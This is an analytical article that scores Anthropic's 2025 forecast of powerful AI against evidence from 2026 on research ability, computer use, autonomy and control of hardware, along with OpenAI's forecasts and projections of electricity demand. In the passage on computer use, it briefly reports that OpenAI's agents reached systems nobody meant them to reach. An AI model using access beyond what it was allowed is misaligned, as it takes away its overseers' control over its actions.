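### Scoring the 2025 forecasts

In March 2025, Anthropic said publicly that it expected powerful AI, which it defined in four parts, by late 2026 or early 2027. As of December 2026, a few months of that period remain.

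The first part of Anthropic's forecast was that the system would match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. AI has come closest in mathematics, where OpenAI claims that one of its models has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In AI research the gap is still large. Favaro and Clark wrote that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-defined experiment but was much weaker at choosing what to work on. They took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what to do next. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. When they repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Great scientists stand out for choosing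 well, so Anthropic's own evidence counts against this part of its forecast.

The forecast AI was also supposed to be able to use every interface available to a person working at a computer. AI has come closest to meeting this part of the forecast. Anthropic described an engineer who gave Claude access to a cluster where tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. OpenAI's agents have used systems that nobody meant them to reach. Most of this evidence concerns code and networks, though, and "every interface" also includes audio, video and mouse control.

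The third part was the ability to work alone for long periods, up to weeks. METR's figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview meets a standard of hours but is well short of weeks. In June Anthropic expected AI to be able to do tasks of several days during 2026 and tasks of weeks in 2027, so its own trend line puts this part later than the date it gave the public. In October Anthropic's staff told METR that their research advanced mainly with AI's help and that AI did little of the work entirely alone.

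The last part of Anthropic's forecast was that AI would control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools. A model can already send commands to a machine connected to a network, which might meet the literal wording. But Favaro and Clark wrote that robotics "might quickly follow" self-improving AI, so Anthropic still placed the broader ability in the future.

No publicly known system meets all four parts, and it would take a very sudden change for one to appear by early 2027. Anthropic has unreleased models that are better than its public ones, but METR saw data on those too and still found people in charge of the research. The Redwood researcher who examined this forecast in 2025 thought that for it to come true, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering at a company like Anthropic by about December 2026. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still direct and review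 it.

The looser version of the forecast, that someone would build powerful AI before January 2029, remains open. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that it expected "transformative" AI to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with the original date but allows more time. Anthropic did not say whether its expected date had moved, nor did it openly admit a miss, though the original deadline had not yet passed.

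OpenAI made fewer checkable forecasts. In May 2025, Altman told senators that AI might bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026. Six months later, the company told the public to expect "very small discoveries." If the Navier–Stokes result holds up, the later forecast was too low and Altman's was closer, though one result in mathematics is not a wave of breakthroughs across climate, health and national security.

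The forecasts about electricity look less accurate. Anthropic had told the White House that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 megawatts, less than a fifth of that. The forecast could still prove right, because 2027 has not begun and developers could link several sites for one training run. Anthropic's target of 50 new gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027 would take about 53 sites the size of Colossus 2. The country added about 48.6 gigawatts of generating capacity of all kinds in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

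Anthropic's models improved quickly without any five-gigawatt training run, and METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up to match. Anthropic's 2025 filing was a fairly good guide to AI's abilities but a much worse one to how many power plants the country needed for training. Companies also need electricity to serve their customers, though, and Anthropic had mentioned that demand in the filing without estimating it.
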